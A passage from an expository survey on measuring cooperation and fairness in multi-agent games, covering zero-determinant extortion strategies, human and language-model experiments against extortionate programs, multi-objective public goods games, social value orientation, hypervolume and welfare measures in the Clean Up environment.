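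The partner can do no better than this. If it always defects, both players get 1 point a round, so giving in earns the partner an extra 0.91. A larger χ gives the extortioner a larger share but leaves the partner less to gain from cooperating. As χ grows, the extortioner's best possible payoff approaches 4.33 and the partner's falls towards 1.

Press and Dyson also simulated a partner that repeatedly made small changes to its strategy to raise its own score. With χ = 5, all ten runs they show ended with the highest scores the line allows, 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the partner. A learner that optimizes only its own score can therefore train itself to be exploited. A partner who suspects that the extortioner might change its strategy can instead refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide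 a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing.

### Extortionate and generous lines

With the player's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the partner's on the vertical axis, the line for χ = 3 runs from (1, 1) to (3.73, 1.91), rising 1 point for every 3 points to the right. Apart from its starting point, it lies below the diagonal on which both players earn the same. With χ = 1, the line is the diagonal, and tit for tat is one of the strategies that enforce it.

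A generous zero-determinant strategy replaces P with R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, so that own − R = χ(partner − R). With the usual payoffs, its line ends at (3, 3) and lies above the diagonal everywhere else. When the players fall short of full cooperation, the generous player loses more than its partner, relative to R.

Stewart and Plotkin (2012), in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, entered one strategy of each type in a tournament. Extort-2 and the generous ZDGTFT-2 both have χ = 2, so their lines are parallel. The table gives their long-run payoffs per round against six partners, with the strategy's own payoff first. The payoffs were calculated from the strategies' probabilities of cooperating.

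| Partner | Extort-2 | ZDGTFT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.50, 2.25 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| Random | 2.47, 1.74 | 2.12, 2.56 |
| Always defect | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.78, 1.89 |
| Tit for tat | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| A copy of itself | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| The other strategy | 2.33, 1.67 | 1.67, 2.33 |

Extort-2 never scores less than its opponent and ZDGTFT-2 never scores more, but ZDGTFT-2 has the higher average over the six rows, 2.26 points to Extort-2's 1.88. The difference comes from each strategy's matches against tit for tat and against a copy of itself. Tit for tat keeps the two players' payoffs equal, and the only point on Extort-2's line with equal payoffs is (1, 1).

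The tournament had 19 strategies and produced the same reversal. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* lists ZDGTFT-2 as first by average score and 16th by matches won, while Extort-2 came 18th by score and second by wins, behind always defect. Extort-2 won its matches with low scores, while ZDGTFT-2 earned 3 points a round with every partner that kept cooperating.

### What a strategy guarantees against any partner

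A zero-determinant strategy enforces the same linear relation between the two players' payoffs whoever the partner is, whereas tournament scores depend on who enters. Researchers have looked for other properties that hold with any partner. Akin calls a strategy "good" if it cooperates in the first round and after every round of mutual cooperation, and if it ensures that a partner can average R or more only when both players average exactly R. The partner then has nothing to gain by abandoning mutual cooperation, and it can't lower the other player's payoff below R without lowering its own.

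The second condition reduces to two inequalities. Let p₂ be the probability that the player cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected, p₃ the probability after it defected and its partner cooperated, and p₄ the probability after both defected. With the usual payoffs, the strategy is good if ⅔p₃ and p₄ are both less than 1 − p₂.

Tit for tat passes, and so does ZDGTFT-2, whose values of ⅔ and ¼ are both below its limit of ⅞. Always cooperate fails because its limit is zero. Pavlov narrowly fails because its p₄ equals its limit of 1. A partner who always defects against Pavlov averages 3 points a round, the same as from steady cooperation, while Pavlov averages half a point. Extortioners fail the first condition because they sometimes defect after mutual cooperation.

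A strategy that is good in Akin's sense can still treat its partner harshly, because Akin's test is only about what a partner can gain by deviating. Grim trigger passes the test, but Akin describes a partner that defects after mutual cooperation and cooperates after every other outcome. Once that partner has defected, grim trigger defects forever while the partner keeps cooperating, so grim trigger earns 5 points a round and the partner earns nothing.

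In *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) divide many well-known strategies into two classes. Partners aim for both players to earn R and punish anyone who won't go along. Rivals make sure they never earn less than their opponent. Tit for tat and grim trigger are partners when the game is likely to continue for long enough, while always defect and the extortioners are rivals. Always cooperate is neither, because it shares R with willing players but cannot punish the others.

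If the expected number of rounds is finite, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival, because a partner must never be the first to defect and a rival must never be the first to cooperate. In an endless game where later rounds count as much as early ones, the first move no longer matters, and tit for tat is both. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports that a supercomputer search found other such strategies among those that remember three rounds.

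An assessor needs to know an agent's rule to make these classifications, but often doesn't. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2019) estimates the four probabilities of cooperating from a record of play and measures how far they are from the nearest extortionate strategy. In a tournament of 204 strategies, the top performers extorted some opponents and not others. One overall label would have hidden this, so the measure is most informative when calculated separately for each opponent.

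### Extortioners in a population

Dyson concluded from Stewart and Plotkin's results that the strategy with the best outcome was the worst for evolution, taking matches won as the measure of evolutionary success. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak disagreed in their comment on Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012). A successful strategy spreads, so its users meet one another more often. If two extortioners each demand twice the other's gain, both gain nothing.

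Whether Extort-2 or ZDGTFT-2 earns more depends on the size of the population. Suppose a population contains both strategies and every member plays every other. With two members, Extort-2 averages 2.33 points a round and ZDGTFT-2 averages 1.67. With three, the two strategies earn the same average. With four or more, ZDGTFT-2 earns more in any mixture, even though it scores less than Extort-2 whenever the two meet. Its lead approaches 0.67 points a round as the population grows.

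This agrees with more general results. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that extortion does well head to head but that generous strategies replace it in large evolving populations. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak also report that small populations and short games favour rivals. In their account, extortion can help cooperation start, because extortioners never lose to unconditional defectors and so can spread among them by chance. Once extortioners are common, more cooperative strategies can take over.

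### People facing extortionate and generous programs

Extortion works best when the partner adapts to maximise its own payoff. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested whether people adapt this way. Each of 60 biology students played 60 rounds for money against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. The strong version of each type had χ = 3 and the mild version χ = 1.5. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program.

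All four programs gave the students a financial reason to cooperate in every round. If they had, the extortioners would have earned the most. Instead, the strong extortioner earned €0.192 a round and the mild one €0.208, while the strong generous program earned €0.237 and the mild one €0.235. The extortioners still earned more than their human opponents, as the payoff relation they enforce guarantees. Excluding the €10 attendance fee, students earned about €0.13 a round against the strong extortioner, compared with €0.28 against the strong generous program.

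The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortioners and in 67.7% against generous programs. With generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With extortioners, it rose only from 30% to 40%, an increase that could be due to chance, and a third of these students did not cooperate at all in the last ten rounds.

Students paid to punish the program by refusing to cooperate. Against the strong extortioner, cooperating 10% less cost a student €0.011 a round and the program €0.029, or 2.6 times as much. Under the linear payoff relation the program enforces, the ratio should be 3, so the larger the share an extortioner demands, the less its partner pays for each euro the extortioner loses.

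Hilbe and colleagues suggest that concern for fairness was an important reason for the refusals, and more than half of the participants said equality affected their decisions. Simple reciprocity could also explain much of the difference. Students cooperated in 81% of rounds after the program cooperated and in 22% after it defected. The generous programs always opened with cooperation and the extortioners with defection, so students who merely copied the program's last move would have treated the two types differently from the start.

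People's beliefs about their opponent also matter. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak report that in a later experiment, participants who knew they were facing a program cooperated equally with extortionate and generous programs. Equal cooperation favours the extortioner, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) report in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* that extortion can earn more than generosity.

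People also try extortion themselves. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that it succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, attempts at extortion caused cooperation to break down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners outcompeted their partners but earned less than generous players, until a €10 bonus for competitive success made up the difference. Rewarding a player for finishing ahead can therefore make extortion profitable in games where it otherwise would not be.

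### Language models facing the same programs

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) matched five language models with the four programs from the 2014 experiment. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program. The instructions told the model to maximise its total score and, unlike the students' instructions, gave the exact number of rounds.

Payoffs alone are especially uninformative in this test because, over a long match, the program's strategy makes its payoff a linear function of the model's, so recording both adds little to recording one. Jung and colleagues therefore measured how the models changed their behaviour. Regime discrimination is a model's cooperation rate with generous programs minus its rate with extortionate ones. The conditional cooperation drop is its cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after it cooperated and the program defected.

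Both measures can range from −1 to 1. Tit for tat would score exactly 1 on the second but about 0.89 on the first, because it takes a few rounds to settle into defection against the extortioners. A player that always cooperates would score 0 on both. The students' cooperation rates in the 2014 experiment give a regime discrimination of about 0.33.

| Model | Type | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop |
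|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, while the instruction-tuned models in this test gave only a brief justification with each move. Jung and colleagues conclude that reasoning models adapt to their opponents and that instruction-tuned models comply passively. The averages fit this description, but Olmo, a reasoning model, adapted less than Gemma, an instruction-tuned one. The test covered only five models, all small, so it is hard to separate the effect of training type from other differences between them. Llama cooperated more with extortioners than with generous programs, and more after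 a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

These measures reward a model for resisting extortion even when resistance lowers its own payoff and the other player's. Against extortioners, the reasoning models' results clustered near 1 point for each player, whereas full cooperation with the strong extortioner would have earned a model about 1.91 points a round in the long run. Refusing to cooperate makes sense if the other player might offer better terms, but these extortioners were programs that never changed their strategies.

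Qwen's written reasoning shows that it sometimes defected for a different reason. It estimated the probability that the program would cooperate and calculated that defecting would give it a higher payoff in the current round, which is true at any probability. But it ignored how its move would affect the program's later moves. Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move for a single round may not produce the highest total. Qwen's regime discrimination rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous programs. Llama's barely changed, from −0.12 to −0.10. Jung and colleagues tried the reminder on only these two models, so it is unclear whether it would help reasoning models in general.

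## Public goods games that score individual and group payoffs separately

A public goods game extends the conflict of interest in the two-player prisoner's dilemma to a group. Each of n players has some coins and chooses whether to invest them in a common pot or keep them. The organiser multiplies the pot by a factor f and divides it equally among all players, including those who invested nothing.

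Each invested coin returns f/n coins to the investor and f coins to the group as a whole. If f is between 1 and n, investing makes the group richer and the investor poorer, so the game is mixed-motive. If f is below 1, investing shrinks the group's total. If f is above n, even a player who cares only about its own coins gains by investing.

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, split each player's earnings into two numbers:

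collective reward C = f × (coins invested by all players) / n

individual reward I = coins the player kept

The pair (C, I) is a payoff vector, meaning a payoff with more than one component. The table shows one player's vectors when two players have 4 coins each and f is 1.5.

| | Partner invests | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player invests** | (6, 0) | (3, 0) |
| **Player keeps** | (3, 4) | (0, 4) |

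Adding the two components gives the player's total coins: 7 for keeping while the other invests, 6 if both invest, 4 if both keep, and 3 for investing while the other keeps. These totals make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

The collective reward is the player's own share of the pot, not the others' score. If both players keep their coins, the collective reward is 0, but the partner still has 4 coins. An assessor who wants to know how the partners did must also record their payoffs.

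### When agents cooperate

Each agent turns its vector into a single utility, C<sup>β</sup> + I, where the preference parameter β can differ between agents. At β = 1, utility is the number of coins. When C is greater than 1, raising β makes coins from the pot count for more.

When β = 2 and the partner invests, investing is worth 6² = 36 and keeping is worth 3² + 4 = 13. If the partner keeps its coins, investing is worth 9 and keeping is worth 4. Investing is better either way, so the dilemma disappears. When β = 0.5, keeping is better either way. When β is between about 1.12 and 1.26, each player does best by matching its partner's choice, so mutual investment and mutual keeping are both equilibria.

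Agents that cooperate more do not always end up with more coins. With f = 0.5 and β = 3, a player's best reply is to invest if its partner invests with probability above about 0.6. If both invest, each ends up with 2 coins instead of 4, but they prefer this result because 2³ is 8.

Interpreting a value of β also requires knowing the unit of payment. With f = 1.5 and β = 2, two players with 4 coins each prefer investing together, worth 36, to keeping their coins, worth 4. If the same 4 coins count as 0.4 of a larger unit, the preference reverses, because investing together is worth 0.6² = 0.36 and keeping is worth 0.4.

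Orzan and colleagues also trained a pool of 20 agents by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. In each iteration, four agents played ten rounds with a random f between 0.5 and 6.5. With β = 1, the agents learned to invest when f was above 4 and to keep their coins when it was below 1, with some cooperation in between. With β = 0.5, they mostly kept their coins at every f, even when investing would have returned more coins to them than they put in. With β of 2 or more, they cooperated much more in all the games.

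When agents had mixed preferences, with each agent's β drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, cooperation broke down at f = 3.5 and f = 6.5. Wider distributions increased cooperation in all the games. The average preference in a group is therefore a poor predictor of how the group will behave.

Uncertainty about f made agents more cooperative in games where an agent earns more by keeping its coins. Orzan and colleagues attribute this to training on many games at once. An agent that cannot tell which game it is playing may invest because it learned to do so in games where investing earns more.

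### Averaging before or after applying utility

An assessor can average an agent's payoff vectors across episodes before or after applying the utility function. Suppose half the episodes give payoffs of (10, 0), half give (0, 10), and utility is the product of the two numbers. Averaging first gives (5, 5), which has a utility of 25, while applying the utility function first gives 0 in every episode and therefore an average of 0.

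Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal-form games*, call these scalarised expected returns (average first) and expected scalarised returns (utility first). They recommend averaging first when a user plays many times and cares about the average payoff, and applying utility first when the result of a single play matters. If the two numbers are the payoffs of two people who meet every day, taking turns leaves each with an average of 5 a day, and 25 is a reasonable score. If every episode involves two new people, one of them always gets nothing. An average of (5, 5) doesn't show whether the episodes were equal or one-sided, so assessors should keep the results of individual episodes.

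Averaging first can give a lower score. If utility is the sum of the squared payoffs, averaging first gives 50 and applying utility first gives 100. With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference.

The order can also determine whether a game has an equilibrium. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a game in which two agents receive the same vector, whose components always add up to 4. One agent's utility is the sum of the squared components, which is higher when they are far apart, while the other's is their product, which is highest when they are equal. If the agents average first, the game has no equilibrium, because each agent can always undo what the other has done.

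If the agents apply utility before averaging, one equilibrium produces the vector (3, 1) half the time and (1, 3) the other half. The agent that wants imbalance gets a utility of 10 either way. If they average first, the same behaviour gives (2, 2) and a utility of 8, so this agent would do better by always choosing the same side.

This distinction also affects what β measures. Orzan and colleagues' equilibrium analysis averages the coins from the pot before applying the utility function, so β is better understood there as a measure of how much an agent values those coins. They call agents with β below 1 risk-averse, but in their analysis such an agent is indifferent between a certain 4 coins from the pot and an even chance of 0 or 8, since both average 4. If the utility function were applied before averaging, β = 0.5 would make the certain 4 coins worth 2 and the gamble about 1.41, which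 is risk aversion in the usual sense.

### Reporting a whole front or using known preferences

An assessor with a set of payoff vectors can report the whole Pareto front or use known utility functions to find the results the agents prefer. For a single decision-maker, the complete front always contains a best result if utility never falls when an objective improves. With several agents, a result may also need to be an equilibrium, because otherwise the agents will change their strategies.

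Mannion and Rădulescu's *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games* shows how these requirements can conflict. In their game, each player chooses left or right, and both receive the same vector. It is (3, 1) if both choose left, (1, 3) if both choose right, (1, 2) if only player 1 chooses left and (2, 1) if only player 2 does.

Suppose player 1 cares only about the first number and player 2 only about the second. Player 2 then always chooses right, and player 1 gets 1 whatever it does, so every choice by player 1 is part of an equilibrium. The results range from (1, 2) to (1, 3), but only (1, 3) is on the Pareto front. Learning agents did not reach it in any of 100 training runs.

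For some preferences, no equilibrium is on the front. Mannion and Rădulescu found such cases by searching a grid of strategies, using a utility function that raises each number to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. In one case that is easy to check by hand, player 1 puts all its weight on the first number, and player 2 puts 0.42 on the first and 0.58 on the second. The only equilibrium gives an average of (2.1, 1.45). It is narrowly dominated, because the players could average (2.1, 1.47) by choosing left with different probabilities.

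Mannion and Rădulescu conclude that researchers should prefer the utility-based approach, because a search restricted to the front may find no stable result. This is a strong argument when the aim is to predict where agents will settle or to design a system that stays there, but it matters less when comparing results agents have already produced.

The utility-based approach also requires knowing the agents' preferences, which may be private. Li, Luo and colleagues, in *Achieving Equilibrium Under Utility Heterogeneity*, found that learning agents performed better when they had access to one another's preferences.

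Judging results by the agents' own utilities can also hide a material loss. Orzan and colleagues calculate the price of anarchy, which is the highest total utility the players could reach divided by their total utility in the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that the players lose no utility by acting independently. Orzan and colleagues report this value for every f when β is below 0.5, because the players prefer to keep their coins. With two players and f = 2.5, however, investing everything would give each player 10 coins instead of about 4.

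### How partners move the front

An agent's front also depends on what its partners do. In the public goods game with f = 1.5, an agent can get (3, 0) or (0, 4) if its partner keeps its coins, and (6, 0) or (3, 4) if the partner invests them. The partner's investment moves the same agent's front outwards, since (3, 4) dominates both (3, 0) and (0, 4). Fronts, like own scores, can therefore be compared only between agents that faced the same partners, and even then the partners may respond differently to each agent.

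*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of traffic signals at neighbouring junctions. Each controller is meant to let many vehicles through and to treat its queues fairly. The neighbouring signals determine which vehicles arrive, so they affect whether a controller can do better on one aim without doing worse on the other.

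Lin and colleagues therefore look for a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve one of its objectives without worsening another, given the other agents' strategies. They prove that every finite game they study has at least one, and that weighted sums of the objectives with positive weights can find them all. Agents can randomise between strategies, which fills in any dents in the Pareto front where weighted sums could otherwise miss points.

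In the public goods game with f = 1.5, every combination of choices is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. An agent that switches from keeping to investing always gains coins from the pot and loses coins it could have kept, so neither choice dominates the other. To narrow down the equilibria, one must know how much the agents value each payoff component.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists often summarise how a person weighs their own payoff against someone else's with an angle, called social value orientation. In the test that Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) introduced in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, a person makes six choices about how to divide money between themselves and another person. The test then compares the average amounts:

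angle = arctan((average for the other − 50) / (average for self − 50))

Someone who cares only about their own payoff scores close to 0°. Murphy and colleagues classify people with angles from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic and those from 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial. They classify people above 57.15° as altruistic and those below −12.04° as competitive, meaning that they give up money to stay ahead of the other person.

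The angle was fairly stable when 46 people took the test twice, with a correlation of 0.915 between their scores. In a separate group of 100 people, the angle's correlation with cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma was only 0.239. A person's choices in a game also depend on what they expect the other player to do, which the test does not measure.

Different motives can also produce the same angle. A person who always minimises inequality scores 37.48°, while one who maximises the total payoff can score anywhere from 37.09° to 52.91°. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional questions to separate these two motives. In games with more players, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) puts the average payoff of the others on the second axis, so three others who receive 50 each count the same as three who receive 150, 0 and 0.

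Calculating the angle from game payoffs, instead of from a person's choices in the test, causes further problems. In the opening example, two unconditional cooperators would earn 300 points each and two defectors 100 each. Both pairs get an angle of 45° because the angle depends only on the ratio of the payoffs. Against an unconditional cooperator, the same defector earns 500 points and its partner earns 0, so its angle is 0°. The defector follows the same rule in both games, so the angle reflects its partner's behaviour as well as its own.

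*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) used the angle as an instruction to language models. Eight models played a centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing either to stop and take 75% of a growing sum or to pass to the other player. Passing at the last step leaves both players with nothing in one version of the game and splits the money equally in another.

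Models told to act on a higher angle were generally less likely to stop, except at the last step of the version that could end in nothing, where passing would have hurt both players. Using angles from a human sample reduced the average error between the models' choices and people's by 25% in the version that could end in nothing and by 36% in the version with an equal division. In the former, however, choosing at random matched people better than six of the eight models did.

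Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the original test without assigning them an angle. The results changed with the wording of the prompt and showed signs of order bias. A model's measured angle is therefore weak evidence of a stable preference, even though the model can follow an assigned angle.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume, the single number that summarises a front, is easy to calculate with two objectives. Each result defines a rectangle between itself and the reference point, and the hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover, counting any overlap once. *Multi-Task Learning on Networks* (2021) notes that the calculation can require a great deal of computation when there are many objectives.

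In the opening example, the scores were (704, 199) for always defect, (699, 704) for tit for tat and (600, 1,100) for always cooperate, with own score first. If the aim is to maximise both scores and the reference point is (0, 0), the area can be added up in three strips:

600 × 1,100 + (699 − 600) × 704 + (704 − 699) × 199 = 730,691

An agent's own contribution is the area that would disappear without it.

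| Agent | Calculation | Area only this agent covers |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 600 × (1,100 − 704) | 237,600 |
| Tit for tat | (699 − 600) × (704 − 199) | 49,995 |
| Always defect | (704 − 699) × 199 | 995 |

The remaining 442,101 lies in the rectangles of at least two agents. Always cooperate contributes the most by far, but this depends on the reference point. *GTAlign* (2025), which studies payoffs for users and AI assistants, places the reference point at the lowest payoffs observed, which here would be (600, 199). The rectangle for always cooperate would then have no width and the one for always defect would have no height, so tit for tat would account for the entire hypervolume of 49,995.

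Changing the scale of an axis has a smaller effect. With the reference point at (0, 0), dividing the others' score by 3 to get an average per partner divides every area by 3 and leaves the agents' shares the same. Rescaling both scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 also moves the origin. Using the new origin as the reference point is equivalent to placing it at (600, 199) on the old scale, so only tit for tat contributes. The rescaled hypervolume is about 0.53.

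Hypervolume measures the range of available compromises, so a larger hypervolume does not mean that the agents treat their partners better. Adding the prober, which scored 895 while its partners scored 410, extends that range and raises the hypervolume from 730,691 to 810,056, even though the prober exploits the unconditional cooperator.

Researchers have begun to apply these measures to language models. *Assessing Sovereignty in Multi-Agent Collaborations*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, studies agents that act for organisations and must balance private incentives, shared objectives and operational constraints. It formalises two types of trade-off between such aims and tests agents on several scenarios in CAMEL, an environment where language-model agents work together. It reports that Pareto dominance and hypervolume revealed behaviour that single scores hid.

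The paper also argues for adding constraints, which are limits that a result must meet. In the three-agent example, an assessor might require at least 650 points for the agent and 500 for its partners. Always cooperate fails the first limit and always defect fails the second, so only tit for tat remains. Placing the reference point at (650, 500) gives tit for tat a hypervolume of 49 × 204 = 9,996. The reference point then represents the minimum acceptable scores, and the hypervolume measures how far the results exceed them.

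## Clean Up: similar harvests, different shares

When a game has more than two players, a single number for the others' payoff can hide how they divided it. Researchers often study this division in Clean Up, a video game for artificial agents that works like a public goods game in which players contribute labour instead of coins. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which five agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for every apple they eat.

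Apples grow in an orchard, and they grow faster when a separate river is cleaner. Waste keeps accumulating in the river, and once it covers 40% of the water, no apples grow at all. Each episode starts with the river this polluted, so at least one agent must leave the orchard to clean it before anyone can eat. Agents earn nothing for cleaning, and those who stay in the orchard are closest to the new apples. Agents can also fine one another, which takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target.

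Harvest, a related game, has apples and fines but no river. An eaten apple has a 5% chance of regrowing at each time step if at least three uneaten apples are nearby, a 0.5% chance if only one is, and no chance if none are. Players therefore cooperate by leaving apples uneaten rather than by cleaning the river, as they do in Clean Up.

A group can harvest a lot if some agents always clean the river and the others always eat, because moving between the river and the orchard takes time. Hughes and colleagues trained agents that lose utility when they earn more than others, and in their successful groups two of the five agents cleaned a lot. The group's total can be high whether the cleaners eat their share or nothing at all.

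### Measuring a group's result

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) argued that no single number can adequately describe a group with mixed motives. They proposed four measures: efficiency (the total payoff), equality, sustainability (the average time at which agents collect rewards) and peace (how little time agents spend removed from the game by others).

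Their experiment in a forerunner of Harvest shows why one measure was not enough. The agents first learned to harvest so quickly that the apples ran out. They then learned to hit one another with a beam that removes its target for 25 steps. With fewer agents harvesting at a time, efficiency and sustainability recovered, but peace declined.

Later studies of Clean Up kept the total and the equality measure and added others. If N agents have returns R₁ to R<sub>N</sub>, meaning their payoffs over an episode, the main measures are:

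total return = R₁ + R₂ + … + R<sub>N</sub>

equality = 1 − Σ<sub>i</sub>Σ<sub>j</sub> |R<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>j</sub>| / (2N × total return)

minimum return = the smallest R<sub>i</sub>

Nash welfare = (R₁ × R₂ × … × R<sub>N</sub>)<sup>1/N</sup>

The fraction in the equality formula is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 0 when all returns are equal and (N − 1)/N when one agent has everything. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns. It equals their ordinary average when they are equal and falls below it when they differ.

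The table applies the measures to three invented groups of four agents.

| Group | Returns | Total | Equality | Minimum | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 180, 180, 20, 20 | 400 | 0.6 | 20 | 60 |
| Sharing | 95, 95, 95, 95 | 380 | 1 | 95 | 95 |
| Idle | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

In the specialised group, four pairs of agents differ by 160 points. The formula counts each pair twice, so the Gini coefficient is 1,280/3,200, or 0.4.

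A family of welfare functions called α-fairness covers three of these measures. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) defines α-fairness as the sum of R<sub>i</sub><sup>1−α</sup>/(1 − α) over all agents, or the sum of log R<sub>i</sub> when α is 1. With α = 0, it is the total return. With α = 1, it ranks groups in the same order as Nash welfare, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of the minimum return.

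The specialised group ranks first at α = 0, but the sharing group overtakes it once α exceeds about 0.13. The idle group comes last at every α, since each of its members earns less than every member of the other groups. Ranking by equality alone puts the idle group above the specialised one, even though the specialised group Pareto-dominates it. An equality measure can therefore supplement a measure of payoffs but not replace it.

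### Selecting by total return or by Nash welfare

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tests how much the choice of measure matters when researchers select agents. All the agents learned independently with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Plain PPO agents were trained to maximize only their own rewards. The rest had one of three social preferences: benevolence, which values other agents' average outcome; social value orientation, which fixes the weights on an agent's own and others' outcomes; and inequity aversion, which penalizes being ahead or behind.

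An agent with a social preference needs to know something about how the others are doing. "True-reward" agents could read the others' rewards directly, while "self-referenced" agents could see only what the others observed and did. Each self-referenced agent learned to predict its own reward and used this model to estimate what it would have received in another agent's place. Some versions added a look-ahead that estimates the reward the other agent can expect next, so an agent that has just cleaned the river gets credit for the apples about to grow.

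Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of three, five and seven agents. With five agents, they compared 108 settings on three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random draws in a training run. They scored each setting by its mean result minus the standard deviation across seeds, once using total return and once using Nash welfare. They then trained the selected settings from scratch on eight seeds not used in the selection, which prevents a lucky tuning run from inflating the reported results.

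The table gives results on the held-out seeds for groups of five. Each type of agent uses the setting selected by total return, and the self-referenced inequity-averse agents use the look-ahead.

| Agents | Total | Nash welfare | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| True-reward, benevolent | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| True-reward, social value orientation | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
| True-reward, inequity-averse | 964 | 178 | 96 |
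| Self-referenced, benevolent | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Self-referenced, inequity-averse | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

Among the agents with social preferences, selecting by total return on the tuning seeds picked the true-reward agents with social value orientation, which harvested 1,405 apples on the held-out seeds with a Nash welfare of 65. Selecting by Nash welfare picked the self-referenced inequity-averse agents, which harvested 1,353 apples with a Nash welfare of 270. Their harvest was less than 4% smaller, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimates, but their poorest agent earned 252 points, compared with 5 for the poorest agent in the first group.

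The groups also divided the work differently. The two poorest agents did 86% of the cleaning in the groups selected by total return and 51% in those selected by Nash welfare. An equal split would have given them 40%.

Sharing reduced the harvest more in other comparisons. The true-reward benevolent agents harvested 1,530 apples, the best total in the table, and the self-referenced inequity-averse agents fell about 12% short of that. With three agents, the true-reward benevolent group harvested 1,010 apples and the group selected by Nash welfare harvested 768. With seven, the totals were 2,609 and 1,953. Even the seven-agent group selected by Nash welfare was far from equal, since its two poorest members did 86% of the cleaning and got 5% of the apples.

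For a single type of agent, the same setting usually gave both the highest total return and the highest Nash welfare. The best setting differed between the two measures for 7 of 21 types in groups of three, 5 in groups of five and 6 in groups of seven. Most settings that produced more apples also divided them more evenly, because in the settings that produced few, almost no agent ate. With five agents, the two measures began to diverge above about 1,000 apples, where some settings raised the total further by leaving a few agents with little.

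When the measures selected different settings for the same type of agent, the effect was inconsistent. The true-reward agents with social value orientation later harvested 1,710 apples with the setting selected by Nash welfare and 1,405 with the one selected by total return, but the Nash welfare setting still left one agent with nothing. Three tuning seeds are evidently too few to choose reliably between settings with similar scores. The choice of measure mattered more in comparisons between types of agents.

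Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards mislead inequity-averse agents. An agent that has just eaten seems much better off than one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner may soon eat too, and a strong penalty for being better off makes agents stop eating. They did not test this explanation directly, and the true-reward agents in the table had no look-ahead. Adding look-ahead doubled the harvest of the self-referenced inequity-averse agents, so look-ahead may explain their advantage better than their lack of access to others' rewards does.

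The result also depended on the agents seeing the whole map. When each agent saw only a 15 × 15 window around itself, the self-referenced inequity-averse agents harvested no apples without memory and only about 400 with it. The self-referenced benevolent agents still harvested about 1,280 without memory.

### Dividing apples and dividing work

Kim and Sycara developed FCGrad, a training method meant to raise the group's harvest without sacrificing individual agents. Each agent calculates one gradient for its own return and one for the group's average return. Each gradient is the direction of change in the agent's behaviour that would most increase that return. If the two conflict, the agent follows the gradient for whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return. An agent that earns less than average can therefore improve its own return without making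 the group worse off.

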